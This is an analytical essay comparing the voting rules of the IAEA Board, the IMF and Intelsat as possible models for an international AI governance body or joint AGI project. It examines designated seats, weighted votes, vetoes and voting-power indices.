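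The votes had much less effect on Iran. Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the Agency had been unable for nearly a year to verify Iran's previously declared enriched uranium. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The September resolution was the first referral of Iran to the Security Council in twenty years. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility", and Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* describes it as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto Security Council sanctions.

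No member of the Board has a veto, but the Board's strongest measure is to refer a case to the UN Security Council, where five members do. Designers of an AI agency who copy the Board's voting rule should also check where the agency would refer its cases. If they go to the Security Council, the United States and China will each be able to block enforcement against themselves or a friendly state.

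### Whose conduct the Board can judge

The NPT makes inspections compulsory for all members except the five nuclear-weapon states. Under the Statute, the IAEA can apply safeguards (inspections and accounting checks) to a country's own activities "at the request of a State". All five have volunteered some civilian facilities, but they choose which ones to offer and exclude their weapons sites. The Agency inspects only a few of the facilities offered, because checking a country that already has the bomb does little to reveal who else might be building one.

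As a result, the thirty governors from countries outside the five vote mainly on one another's compliance, not on the five countries' arsenals. India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, sit on the Board and vote on whether Iran has kept its promises under that treaty.

An AI agency with the same division of duties would let Chile vote on whether Chad was hiding an illegal data centre, but neither country could vote on a training run in California. Changing the seats or majorities wouldn't fix this. The United States and China would have to accept compulsory inspection of their own companies, and the agency's charter would have to forbid certain training runs unless the Board approved them. With those two changes, the IAEA's voting rule would let eighteen members refuse an American project, so the frontier states would probably ask for a veto or more votes before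 accepting it.

### Who would get the designated seats for AI?

The nuclear experience suggests that governments would fight hard over the definition of "most advanced". The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) includes a list of indicators that a group of experts drew up in the 1990s. Some were easy to count, such as power reactors, uranium output and patents. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country could reprocess fuel. A few, including "commitment to universal nuclear disarmament", were hard to measure. The experts broadly agreed on the list but not on how much each item should count.

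The Board's chairman thought the list of indicators could serve as a guideline without weights. That was reasonable for nuclear technology, where the same countries tended to lead on many indicators. It would work badly for AI, because the countries that build the best models aren't always the ones that produce the equipment for making advanced chips.

Suppose an AI agency designates five leaders worldwide and adds the most advanced member in each of the IAEA's eight areas that has none of the five. Its charter could define "most advanced" in either of these ways:

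- **Models built.** The agency ranks members by the performance, on its own tests, of general-purpose models that developers based in the country trained from scratch during the previous two years.
- **Place in the chip supply chain.** The agency ranks members by how far world production of advanced AI chips would fall within a year if suppliers in that country stopped delivering.

Nobody has run either ranking, so the names below are informed guesses.

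| Seat | Models built | Place in the chip supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| Five worldwide | United States, China, France, South Korea, and Britain or Canada | United States, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany |
| Latin America | Brazil | Mexico, Costa Rica or Brazil |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | No clear leader |
| Africa | South Africa, Egypt or Nigeria | No clear leader |
| Middle East and South Asia | United Arab Emirates, India or Israel | Israel |
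| South East Asia and the Pacific | Singapore or Australia | Malaysia or Singapore |

Both definitions produce ten designated seats, but they favour different countries. The Netherlands gets a near-permanent seat under the chip-based definition because of ASML, but has to stand for election under the model-based one. India has a better chance of a regional seat based on its models than on its place in the chip industry. Chad gets no designated seat under either definition and would depend on an elected seat, as it does at the IAEA.

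Under the chip definition, Taiwan would rank near the top because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. But it isn't a member of the United Nations, and China would almost certainly refuse to join a body that seated Taiwan as a state. China itself might miss the top five because its best chip factories trail Taiwan's. It couldn't get the Far East seat either, since Japan and South Korea would already cover that area. An agency that left out one of the two frontier states would be of little use, so its founders would probably raise the number of seats, as the IAEA did in 1984, until every member they needed had one.

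The model definition has a different weakness. Below the top two countries, the ranking depends on small gaps and accounting choices. Britain's rank, for instance, would depend on whether Google DeepMind's models count as British or American. A government could also buy American chips, hire a foreign team and train one good model just before the ranking. That would be expensive, but a permanent seat might be worth the money.

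It would be more sensible to reserve some seats under each definition. Three seats for models and four for chip supply, plus the regional seats, would include both frontier states and the main suppliers without treating the two kinds of importance as the same. The charter should also require experts outside the Board to redo the ranking every few years. Under the IAEA's method, the outgoing Board designates the next one, so a country that had fallen behind would help decide whether it keeps its own seat. Suppliers could still lose their seats, as Belgium and the other uranium producers did within sixteen years.

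## How weighted voting works in the IMF, and how to measure a vote's power

Each governor on the IAEA's Board has one vote. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, instead gives its 191 members votes mostly according to the size of their economies. The United States has 831,394 votes, and Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people, has 1,477. But a member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its influence, which also depends on the majority required and on how many votes each of the other members has.

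### From quotas to votes

Every member has a quota, the sum it must pay into the Fund. The IMF states quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own unit of account, worth about $1.30 each at the end of 2024. The Fund's founding treaty, which the Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985) reproduces, gives each member two kinds of votes:

- **Quota votes:** one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota.
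- **Basic votes:** an equal share of 5.502% of all votes.

IMF members held a total of 5,041,052 votes on 30 April 2025, according to *Appendix I. International Reserves* (2025) in the IMF's annual report appendices. Basic votes make up 5.502% of the total, or about 277,000, and each of the 191 members gets 1,452 of them. The United States gets another 829,942 votes for its quota of 82,994.2 million SDRs, while Tuvalu gets another 25 for its quota of 2.5 million SDRs.

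| Member | Quota votes | Basic votes | Total | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 829,942 | 1,452 | 831,394 | 16.49% |
| India | 131,144 | 1,452 | 132,596 | 2.63% |
| Netherlands | 87,365 | 1,452 | 88,817 | 1.76% |
| Chad | 1,402 | 1,452 | 2,854 | 0.06% |
| Tuvalu | 25 | 1,452 | 1,477 | 0.03% |

The old treaty text, quoted by the Parliament of Australia, gave each member a fixed 250 basic votes. A fixed number becomes a smaller share of the total as quotas grow. If the old rule still applied, basic votes would now make up only 1% of the total, and Tuvalu would have 275 votes instead of 1,477. Small states negotiating over an AI body should therefore ask for basic votes to be set as a percentage of all votes.

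Quotas themselves start from a formula that members agreed in 2008:

Calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the country's share of the world total, and the IMF rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The GDP variable is 60% GDP at market exchange rates and 40% GDP adjusted for local prices. Openness counts payments to and from other countries. Variability measures how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate, which is a rough sign of how likely it is to need a loan. The exponent of 0.95 slightly favours small countries. A country 1,000 times as large as another on all four measures gets a calculated quota only about 700 times as large.

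The formula guides negotiations but doesn't settle them. Japan still has slightly more votes than China (6.14% against 6.08%), although China's economy is more than four times as large.

The treaty also adjusts votes for two kinds of decision: whether to waive the conditions on a loan, and whether to cut off a member that misuses the Fund's money. Lenders then gain votes and borrowers lose them, by up to a quarter of their quota votes. An AI body could similarly reduce a state's votes when the decision concerns one of its companies.

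### Directors who vote for many countries

Each of the 191 members has a governor, usually the finance minister or the head of the central bank, but the governors normally meet only once a year. An Executive Board of 25 directors runs the Fund from week to week. The United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, Britain and Saudi Arabia each have their own director. The other members form groups called constituencies, each of which elects one director.

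A director must cast all of a constituency's votes together. Bangladesh is in the same constituency as India, so it can't vote the other way when the two disagree. India has 86% of the constituency's votes, so it doesn't need Bangladesh's support to choose the director.

The Netherlands does better under this system. It has less than 2% of the Fund's votes, but its constituency, which includes Belgium, Ukraine, Israel and twelve other countries, has 5.46%, more than Germany. The Netherlands supplies about a third of those votes, and Dutch and Belgian directors have taken turns representing the group. Chad belongs to a group of seventeen African countries that together have 1.40% of the Fund's votes. Chad supplies only 4% of the group's votes, so the group's director has little reason to put Chad's wishes ahead of those of Kenya or the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

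In November 2024 the Board gained its 25th director, to give sub-Saharan Africa a third seat. The region's three directors represent 45 countries but together have only 4.6% of the votes, less than Germany alone. The extra seat gave African countries another voice in Board discussions and left each director with fewer countries to represent, but it gave them no more votes. When the US Treasury suggested the seat, GlobalCapital's *West keeping grip on IMF risks global ‘fragmentation’* quoted observers who complained that the Treasury's ideas for giving developing countries more voice would not give them more votes.

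### The American veto

Most decisions, including those on loans, need only a simple majority of the votes cast, and directors usually settle them by consensus without a formal count. For some decisions, the treaty requires 70% or 85% of all votes in the Fund, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

When a decision needs 85% of the votes, any member with more than 15% can block it. That takes about 756,000 votes, and the United States has 831,394. All the other members together have only 83.5%. The following decisions need 85%, according to a list published by the IMF (2016) and the treaty text.

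| Subject | Decisions that need 85% |
|---|---|
| Membership and votes | Changing quotas, amending the treaty, expelling a member, changing the number of directors, creating a new governing council |
| SDRs | Issuing SDRs, changing the principle for valuing them, approving new official holders |
| Gold | Selling gold, accepting gold as payment |
| Lending | Changing standard repayment periods, ignoring certain loans when calculating how much members may draw freely, using a special account to help developing members |
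| Exchange rates | Making general exchange arrangements, introducing a system of fixed but adjustable rates |

Amendments also need the support of three fifths of the members. The United States can't block decisions that need 70% of the votes, such as setting interest rates on loans or suspending a member's voting rights, unless countries with about another 13.5% join it.

The veto depends as much on the threshold as on the American share. The original treaty, as the US Government published it, required four fifths of the votes to change quotas. At that threshold, blocking a change takes more than 20% of the votes, so the United States would now need allies. Increasing basic votes would also end the veto. If they made up 14.5% of the total instead of 5.5%, the American share would fall just below 15% even if no quota changed. But this would require an amendment, which the United States could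 veto.

Other members can also block these decisions if they vote together. The five original members of the BRICS group (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) have 14.15% of the votes, just short of the share needed. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia, which joined later, bring the total to 16.8%, so the ten together could block any change in quotas, as the United States can alone. Blocking a change keeps the existing quotas in place, which suits the United States. The ten want quotas to change, but they can still use their votes to stop a worse deal.

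### Sixteen years without an agreed realignment

The treaty calls for a review of quotas at least every five years. In December 2010, at the end of the fourteenth review, the governors approved a package that doubled total quotas and moved shares towards fast-growing economies. It took effect only in January 2016, and shares have hardly moved since. China had 6.09% of the votes in April 2017, according to the IMF's *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power* (2017), and 6.08% eight years later.

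The sixteenth review, which governments approved in 2023, increases every member's quota by 50% but leaves their shares unchanged. Janet Yellen, then the US Treasury secretary, defended a proportional increase as the only workable one without a new formula, since it "avoids arbitrarily picking winners and losers". That is a fair point about any single bargain, but proportional increases also let the winners of the previous bargain keep their gains until members agree on a new formula.

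Even this increase has stalled. Members meant to approve it by mid-November 2024, but in April 2026 it was still awaiting approval by the US Congress (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*). *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, says Brazil wanted to move on to redistributing votes but had to wait for this review. In September 2026, BRICS ministers were still asking for the increase to take effect, according to Rediff's *BRICS finance chiefs push for greater emerging market representation* (2026).

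Any redistribution of quota shares now depends on the seventeenth review. In October 2024 a committee of finance ministers said it hoped to see possible approaches, including a new formula, by June 2025. In April 2025 it decided to agree on general principles first, and the IMF (2026) published eight of them a year later. Under these principles, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, but reform should be gradual and avoid "excessive change" in any country's share in a single review. The members still have to develop the new formula.

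Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expect the review to conclude in 2028 and call it the first chance since 2010 to change vote shares significantly. They name American and Japanese reluctance to give China a larger role as an important obstacle. If governments do agree on a realignment in 2028, it will come eighteen years after the last agreement, and they will still need time to ratify it.

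### Counting decisive votes

The Penrose-Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote changes the outcome. The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed the idea in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf developed it independently in the 1960s. In a body of n members, the members other than the one being measured can form 2^(n−1) coalitions, including the empty one. The member's index is the share of these coalitions that would lose without the member but win with it.

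Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Each member faces four possible coalitions of the other two.

| Member | Nobody else in favour | One other in favour | Both others in favour | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (50 votes) | Loses with 50 | Turns B's 49 into 99, or C's 1 into 51, and wins both times | Turns 50 into 100 and wins | 3 times in 4 |
| B (49 votes) | Loses with 49 | Wins with A, but has only 50 with C | A and C already have 51 | 1 time in 4 |
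| C (1 vote) | Loses with 1 | Wins with A, but has only 50 with B | A and B already have 99 | 1 time in 4 |

B has 49 times as many votes as C but exactly the same power, because either can help A win and neither can win without A. If B and C were governments that had paid for 49% and 1% of a joint project, B would have paid 49 times as much as C for the same power.

The index doesn't distinguish between the power to pass proposals and the power to block them. The sociologist James Coleman separated these by dividing the count by the number of winning coalitions to measure blocking power, and by the number of losing coalitions to measure passing power. In the example, three of the eight possible coalitions win. A is essential to all three, so it can block any proposal, while B is essential to only one. A could turn three of the five losing coalitions into winners by joining them, and B could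 turn only one. Coleman's version is more useful for a state that wants to know whether its votes will let it pass proposals or only block them.

The economist Dennis Leech applied these measures to the IMF's 1999 vote shares in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (2002). He found that the United States had considerably more power over ordinary decisions than its 17% of the votes suggested. For decisions that needed a special majority, it had little more than a veto. Leech recommended dropping the special majorities because they made it hard for the Fund to act.

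Members' votes as of April 2025 give similar results. If the total of the other members' votes follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation with 190 of them, the United States is decisive in about 75% of coalitions under a simple majority. China is decisive in about 17%, India in 7 or 8%, the Netherlands in 5% and Chad in less than 0.2%. The United States has under three times as many votes as China but more than four times as much power, because the other members hold their 83.5% of the votes in many small shares that tend to cancel out, so the largest member's vote often decides the result.

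Constituencies partly correct this. On the Executive Board, the other members vote in 24 blocks, which lowers the American figure from about 75% to about 64% by the same calculation. Non-frontier states that expect to agree with one another could likewise reduce a leading state's power in an AI body by committing to vote as a group. The drawback is that a government must sometimes support decisions it opposes, as Bangladesh does when it disagrees with India, which belongs to the same constituency.

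Under the 85% rule, far fewer than one in a thousand coalitions would win. The United States belongs to every winning coalition but can rarely assemble one.

### Not all coalitions are equally likely

The index treats a coalition of the United States and Iran as just as likely as one of the United States and Britain. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis raised this objection in the 1990s to studies of voting in the European Union. Alliances and rivalries can change the results. If A and C in the example are enemies who never vote the same way, C is never decisive and no longer has as much power as B.

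Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who wrote a standard book on voting power, reply that the index measures the power the rules themselves give each member. A government drafting a charter doesn't know who its allies will be in twenty years. It would be unwise to accept a weak vote because today's majority agrees with it, since it would have no protection if that majority changed its mind.

Both sides are right, because the index is useful for comparing draft charters but predicts individual votes poorly. Some alliances in an AI body would also be foreseeable, since UN members have already backed American-led and Chinese-led groups on AI. Negotiators could calculate each state's power twice, once with all coalitions equally likely and once with the likely allies of each frontier state voting together. A middle power with a fair amount of power in the first calculation but almost none in the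 second should ask for different rules or reconsider whom it votes with.

### What votes on AI could measure

IMF quotas are naturally tied to members' economies because the Fund lends money. An AI body could plausibly weight votes by several measures, each favouring different countries. The GDP and population shares in the table below are rough.

| Measure | Who gains most | Who could veto alone under an 85% rule | Main weakness |
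|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | Rich countries and China | The United States (about 26%) and China (about 17%) | India gets under 4% for over a sixth of the world's people |
| Population | India, China and other populous countries | India and China (about 17% each) | The United States gets about 4%, and would probably refuse to join |
| Compute | The two frontier states | The United States, and perhaps China | States earn votes by building what the body may need to limit |
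| Contributions to a shared project | Rich countries willing to pay | Anyone who supplies more than 15% | Poor countries can't afford a meaningful vote |

Compute is the worst of these for non-frontier states. The United States probably has more than half of the world's supercomputing capacity, so under a simple majority it could pass anything by itself. Every other state's power index, including China's, would then be zero. Weighting by compute would also encourage governments to build more data centres to gain votes, even though the body might have to cap training runs.

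Basing votes on contributions makes sense for a project that members pay for, but rich members could buy influence by paying extra. The BRICS ministers raised this problem about the IMF in September 2026, insisting that voluntary payments should not affect voting power. An AI project could accept extra money without giving votes for it, though it might then raise less.

GDP is probably the easiest measure to agree on for general rules, because it gives both frontier states enough weight to consider joining. The European Union's members, with roughly 18% of world GDP, would also have a veto under an 85% rule if they voted as a bloc. Germany, Japan, India, Britain and France could veto decisions by voting together. Chad, with about 0.02% of world GDP, would need another source of votes.

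Basic votes could provide it, but they wouldn't help every non-frontier state. At the IMF, a member gains from a larger pool of basic votes only if it has less than about 0.52% of total quotas. If half of all votes were basic, Chad's share would rise almost fivefold, to 0.28%, while India's would fall from 2.6% to 1.6% and the American share would fall to 9%. Boston University similarly argues that more basic votes would make the Fund more democratic but would have to come with a larger quota for China, whose votes lag behind its economy. In an AI body, India and Chad could both demand fairer weights but want opposite changes.

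### Weights that last longer than the facts behind them

A new data centre or one successful training run may be enough to change a country's position in AI within months. If an AI body revised its voting weights as slowly as the IMF does, it might still be using figures that predate the current technology. Countries that benefit from the old figures could vote to keep them.

The simplest remedy is to recalculate the weights on a fixed date without a vote, as the satellite organisation Intelsat did when it tied votes to members' use of its satellites. The founders could also make the weights expire. For example, each state could revert to an equal share of the votes if the members hadn't agreed on new weights after three years. The states with the most votes would then have a strong reason to negotiate, whereas at the IMF they can simply wait.

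Automatic updates can hurt non-frontier states, however. If votes followed compute and the leaders pulled further ahead, the Netherlands and India would lose votes every year, just when they had more reason to want a check on the leaders. Outdated weights protect countries that are falling behind, which is why Japan has little reason to hurry the IMF. A non-frontier state would therefore do better with votes based on measures that change slowly, such as GDP and population, plus a guaranteed minimum share. The body could still measure compute every few months to decide which data centres to inspect, without changing anybody's votes.

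## How Intelsat tied votes to use, and how the American share fell

Intelsat was an intergovernmental organisation that owned the satellites carrying international telephone calls and television. Its largest member, the United States, gave up votes by agreement, whereas the IMF's largest members have mostly kept their vote shares by waiting. The United States began with 61% of the votes in 1964 and accepted a limit of 40% in 1973. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat as a model for a joint project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable humans at essentially all economically useful cognitive work.

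### Why the United States shared the satellites

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man into space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system. The United States was behind in manned flight but ahead in communications satellites. It could hope to win poor countries over from the Soviet Union by connecting them first, in partnership with other governments.

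Washington also wanted to stop AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, from building the satellite network it was planning. AT&T preferred satellites at medium altitude, which need expensive ground stations. Most of its traffic was with Europe, so it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The government wanted satellites that stay above one point on the Earth and work with simpler stations.

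In 1962 Congress passed a law to create the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). COMSAT (1978) describes itself as a privately owned corporation, but the President appointed three of its fifteen directors. The company raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any international agreement existed. The United States could have built the system alone, but it needed other governments to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies.

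European governments thought about threatening to build a rival system, but their technology wasn't good enough. They negotiated with the United States as a bloc instead. The Americans insisted on inviting Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight, and kept the talks out of the United Nations, where they expected poorer countries to demand one vote per state. The governments reached an agreement in 1964.

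### The interim rules of 1964

*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) contains the rules and lists each member's quota, which was its share of the votes, construction costs and ownership. The Netherlands, for example, had 1% of the votes and owed 1% of the expected construction costs of $200 million.

| Member | Quota |
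|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% |
| Britain | 8.4% |
| France | 6.1% |
| West Germany | 6.1% |
| Twelve other European members | 9.9% |
| Canada | 3.75% |
| Australia | 2.75% |
| Japan | 2.0% |

The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American quota because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

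Later members could receive at most 17% of the votes combined, and the original members' quotas shrank in proportion. This left the United States with at least 50.6%. Forethought gives the opening American share as 60.1%, which is probably an error. The nineteen quotas in the treaty add up to exactly 100% with the American one at 61.0%, and a 17% cut from 60.1% would have left only 49.9%, too little to guarantee a majority.

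Tractatenblad (1966), the Dutch government's treaty series, shows that 26 states outside the original list, including India, had joined on these terms by the deadline of 20 February 1965. All but three signed in the last nine days.

A committee of members ran Intelsat. A member needed a quota of 1.5% for its own seat, so the Netherlands had to share one, perhaps with Belgium. Most of the committee's decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had by itself. Every other member had zero power over those decisions, as measured by the power index used for the IMF.

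On fourteen important matters, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member, the United States, by at least 12.5 percentage points. These matters included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, users' charges, new members' quotas and COMSAT's fee for managing the system. The United States therefore needed allies with 12.5% of the votes. The other members could not pass a decision on these matters without the United States, because together they had only 39%.

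For four of the fourteen kinds of decision (satellite type, budgets, contracts and launches), the required margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 if the committee had not decided within sixty days. The lower margin applied only to the first satellites and to the plan for basic global coverage by late 1967.

### Who could block what

The opening quotas show which allies were enough.

| Members voting with the United States | Their votes | Enough at 12.5? | Enough at 8.5? |
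|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4% | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2% | No | Yes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan, Italy and Switzerland | 12.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5% | Yes | Yes |
| All European members | 30.5% | Yes | Yes |

If the Europeans all refused, the United States could get only another 8.5% of the votes, from Canada, Australia and Japan. Europe could therefore block any of the fourteen matters for sixty days. After that, the additional share the United States needed fell to 8.5% on four of them, so it could build the early system without European consent if those three countries agreed. The requirement never fell that far on the other ten matters, which included users' charges, so Europe could block those indefinitely.

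Western Europe had to stay united to block the United States. Canada, Australia and Japan together were four points short of the 12.5 that the United States needed from other members, and Italy and Switzerland together had 4.2%. With the support of those five countries, the United States could get its way even if Britain, France and West Germany all objected.

When Europe voted as a bloc, the 12.5-point rule left Canada, Australia and Japan with no power. A proposal backed by the United States and Europe passed without their votes, and one that Europe opposed failed even if all three supported it. Under the 8.5-point rule, each of the three could decide the outcome, but only when Europe objected and the other two sided with the United States. In that situation Japan, with 2%, had as much power as Canada, with 3.75%.

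New members weakened Europe further, because the 12.5 and 8.5 points were fixed while the founders' quotas shrank. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan in giving the United States the 12.5 points it needed, and at the full 17% they could do so alone. The United States kept its veto throughout. A middle power that negotiates a blocking minority in an AI body should therefore check whether it would still have one after other countries join.

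Members settled most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. Vote shares still mattered, because Europe's bargaining position depended on what would happen if the committee voted.

### The promise to renegotiate

The 1964 agreement was explicitly temporary. It required the committee to propose permanent arrangements by January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months. Any new agreement had to be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union and give every participating state a chance to influence general policy. Signing in 1965 gave India few votes, but it also gave India a place in the talks that would replace the formula.

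Forethought argues that this promise secured a quick agreement on American terms. Everyone expected Europe's technology to improve, so the Europeans were willing to wait for a better deal. The United States cared most about early decisions, above all the type of satellite. It was willing to give up later influence to control those decisions, and it got the satellites it wanted.

American officials may instead have expected to keep both their technological monopoly and COMSAT's management role indefinitely. If so, they underestimated how much the promise would require them to give up. The treaty fits either explanation, because one of the options it listed for the conference was making the interim arrangements permanent.

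The agreement also had no expiry date and remained in force until a new one replaced it, so the United States kept its majority while the talks continued. The target for a new agreement was January 1970. The conference opened in February 1969 but didn't agree on a text until May 1971, and the new agreement didn't take effect until February 1973.

The other members could not impose new terms either. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) records that the new agreement needed acceptance from two thirds of the old members, together holding two thirds of the quotas. The United States held over half the quotas, so it could have blocked the agreement. It probably accepted because it already had the satellites it wanted, and because refusing would have lost it the goodwill it had shared the system to gain.

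### The permanent rules of 1973

The new agreement divided decisions among three bodies. The first consisted of governments, and the other two consisted of the investors. Each investor was either a government or a telephone company that a government had chosen.

| Body | Votes | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | One per state; two thirds for matters of substance | Decide on amendments to the treaty, confirm the Director General, make recommendations on general policy |
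| Meeting of Signatories | One per investor; two thirds for matters of substance | Set general rules on charges, access and the allocation of capacity |
| Board of Governors | Weighted by use, with a 40% limit | Approve budgets and contracts, plan and run the satellites |

The treaty gave each investor one vote in the Meeting of Signatories, although Forethought's summary describes voting there as weighted. The Meeting could set general rules on charges only if the Board recommended them. Changing those rules therefore required support from the heaviest users on the Board and from a large majority of investors in the Meeting.

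Each member's investment share matched its use of the satellites, and its votes on the Board were based on the part of that use that came mainly from international public services. A member that hardly used the satellites still had a minimum share of 0.05%. Chad, which joined in 1977, could also combine with at least four other small members from its region to claim a Board seat regardless of their traffic. The treaty allowed up to five such groups, alongside about twenty governors who qualified by use.

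If a member's use entitled it to more than 40% of the votes, the Board divided the excess equally among the other governors. Suppose there are twenty governors and the United States accounts for half of all use. Its ten excess percentage points are split among the other nineteen, so each gains about half a point. A governor with 6% rises to 6.5%, while one representing five minimum-share countries rises from 0.25% to about 0.8%. The limit therefore helped the smallest members most, proportionally.

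The Board could approve a substantive decision by either of two routes:

- At least four governors voted in favour, and together they held two thirds of the votes.
- All the governors except at most three voted in favour, however many votes they held.

With 40% of the votes, the United States could block the first route by itself, since the others' 60% fell short of two thirds. But the other nineteen governors could still pass a decision by the second route, so to block it the United States needed three more governors to vote against or abstain. Even if the United States and two large users had two thirds of the votes between them, they couldn't pass anything without a fourth governor.

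By 1973 the United States had lost the power it held in 1964 to pass ordinary decisions and veto important ones on its own. It could still usually block what it strongly disliked, because a country of its size would rarely struggle to find three supporters among twenty governors. An AI body could copy the second route so that a leading state would need a little outside support to veto a decision. But non-frontier states would have to watch who gets the seats, because three governments that depend heavily on the leader would restore its veto.

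The United States also lost control of the management. Under the interim rules, COMSAT was both the American shareholder and the manager of the whole system. It prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and placed the contracts, though the committee had to approve the largest ones. The other members were voting on proposals written by the most powerful member. Under the 1973 agreement, COMSAT managed the system under contract for six more years, and then a Director General appointed by the Board took over. If a joint AI project made a similar change, the company training the model would no longer be the only source of technical advice on whether to deploy it.

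### Competition and privatisation

Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, stayed small, and the serious competition came from Intelsat's own members.

The interim arrangements had ruled out regional systems. Under the 1973 agreement, members that wanted separate satellites for international traffic had to consult the Assembly, which would consider whether the satellites would do Intelsat "significant economic harm". But the Assembly could only make recommendations. Canada had launched a domestic satellite in 1972, and France and Germany launched a joint one on an American rocket in 1974. Europe had its own rocket by 1979 and an operating regional satellite organisation by 1982.

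American companies then asked for permission to compete as well. The challenge began in March 1983 with Orion, a small company that had "no satellites and no known customers", according to Cowhey and Aronson's *The Great Satellite Shootout*. In 1984 President Reagan allowed competition. Intelsat's other members could vote on its budgets and satellites, but those votes did not let them stop the United States from licensing Intelsat's rivals.

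The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable followed in 1988, and cables gradually took over ordinary telephone traffic. Competition on busy routes forced Intelsat to cut its prices, and because it had to charge all users the same rates, poor countries got the lower prices too. Rich members had less and less reason to support this arrangement. The end of the Cold War also removed much of Washington's interest in using satellites to win over poor countries. In *INTELSAT* (Wear, 1995), the organisation's general counsel acknowledged that telecommunications was no longer a young industry that needed governments as patrons. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

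Smaller members gained power within Intelsat while the satellite market was moving outside it. Non-frontier states could likewise gain votes in a joint AI project, but those votes would lose value if companies trained better models outside it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

MacAskill's proposed "Intelsat for AGI" would similarly give several governments votes in a joint project. Satellites and AI differ in at least four ways that affect what those votes would be worth.

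Satellites had military uses, but armed forces could send their secret traffic over separate systems. Separating military from civilian use would be much harder with AGI, because the model that helps a company design a factory could also help an army plan an attack. The United States would therefore have more reason to keep the technology from its partners. Forethought suggests full technical access for a small founding group and more limited access for everyone else. India and Chad would probably get the limited access, and would vote on systems their experts couldn't fully examine.

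Private ownership makes sharing harder too. In the early 1960s the American government had paid for much of the satellite research and controlled all the country's launch rockets, and COMSAT was a new company with no established business to protect. Frontier AI belongs to companies that already have customers and investors, so Washington would have to buy control, negotiate for it or impose it by law before it could offer other states a share. Its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that it can stop a company from serving foreigners, but giving foreigners votes over that company would be a much bigger step.

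The United States needed no foreign technology to build its satellites, but frontier AI depends on Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chip factories, and this dependence favours some non-frontier states. Forethought expects it to give allies a better deal, though possibly after longer negotiations, since Intelsat's were quick partly because Europe had little to bargain with.

The most important difference may be how the leader's advantage changes. Europe could accept weak votes in 1964 because it expected to bargain from a stronger position five years later, and it did. With AI, other countries might catch up by copying published methods and buying cheaper chips, or the leaders might use their own AI to speed up research and pull further ahead. If the gap widens, a promise to renegotiate will do little for the other members, because they will have less to offer when the talks begin.

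Choosing the wrong satellite in 1965 would have been expensive, but Intelsat could have replaced it. An AGI project's early decisions might include who receives the weights and whose orders the model follows, and these could be much harder to reverse. A state that accepted a weak vote for the first five years might get a strong one only after these decisions had been made. Non-frontier states should therefore ask for their full voting rights on such decisions from the start, even if they accept less influence over budgets and contracts.

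Basing votes on use would also create problems. A government could run thousands of automated AI agents just to increase its country's use, though charging for every task would make this expensive. A member that trained its own model, or bought one from a competitor, would use the joint project less and lose votes. India, for example, would have to choose between relying less on the project and keeping its influence there. Most Chadians are not online, so Chad would have few votes beyond whatever minimum the treaty guaranteed.

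If a leader will accept only temporary rules that favour it, the first treaty could include an automatic fallback like the one for outdated voting weights, such as cutting the leader's votes to 40% and opening the Board's second route. An expiry date alone wouldn't be enough, since a leader might be happy to let the body dissolve and go back to deciding everything itself. Even an automatic cut would work only while the leader remained a member, and Intelsat's interim agreement let any member leave at three months' notice.

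## Rules that need two majorities at once

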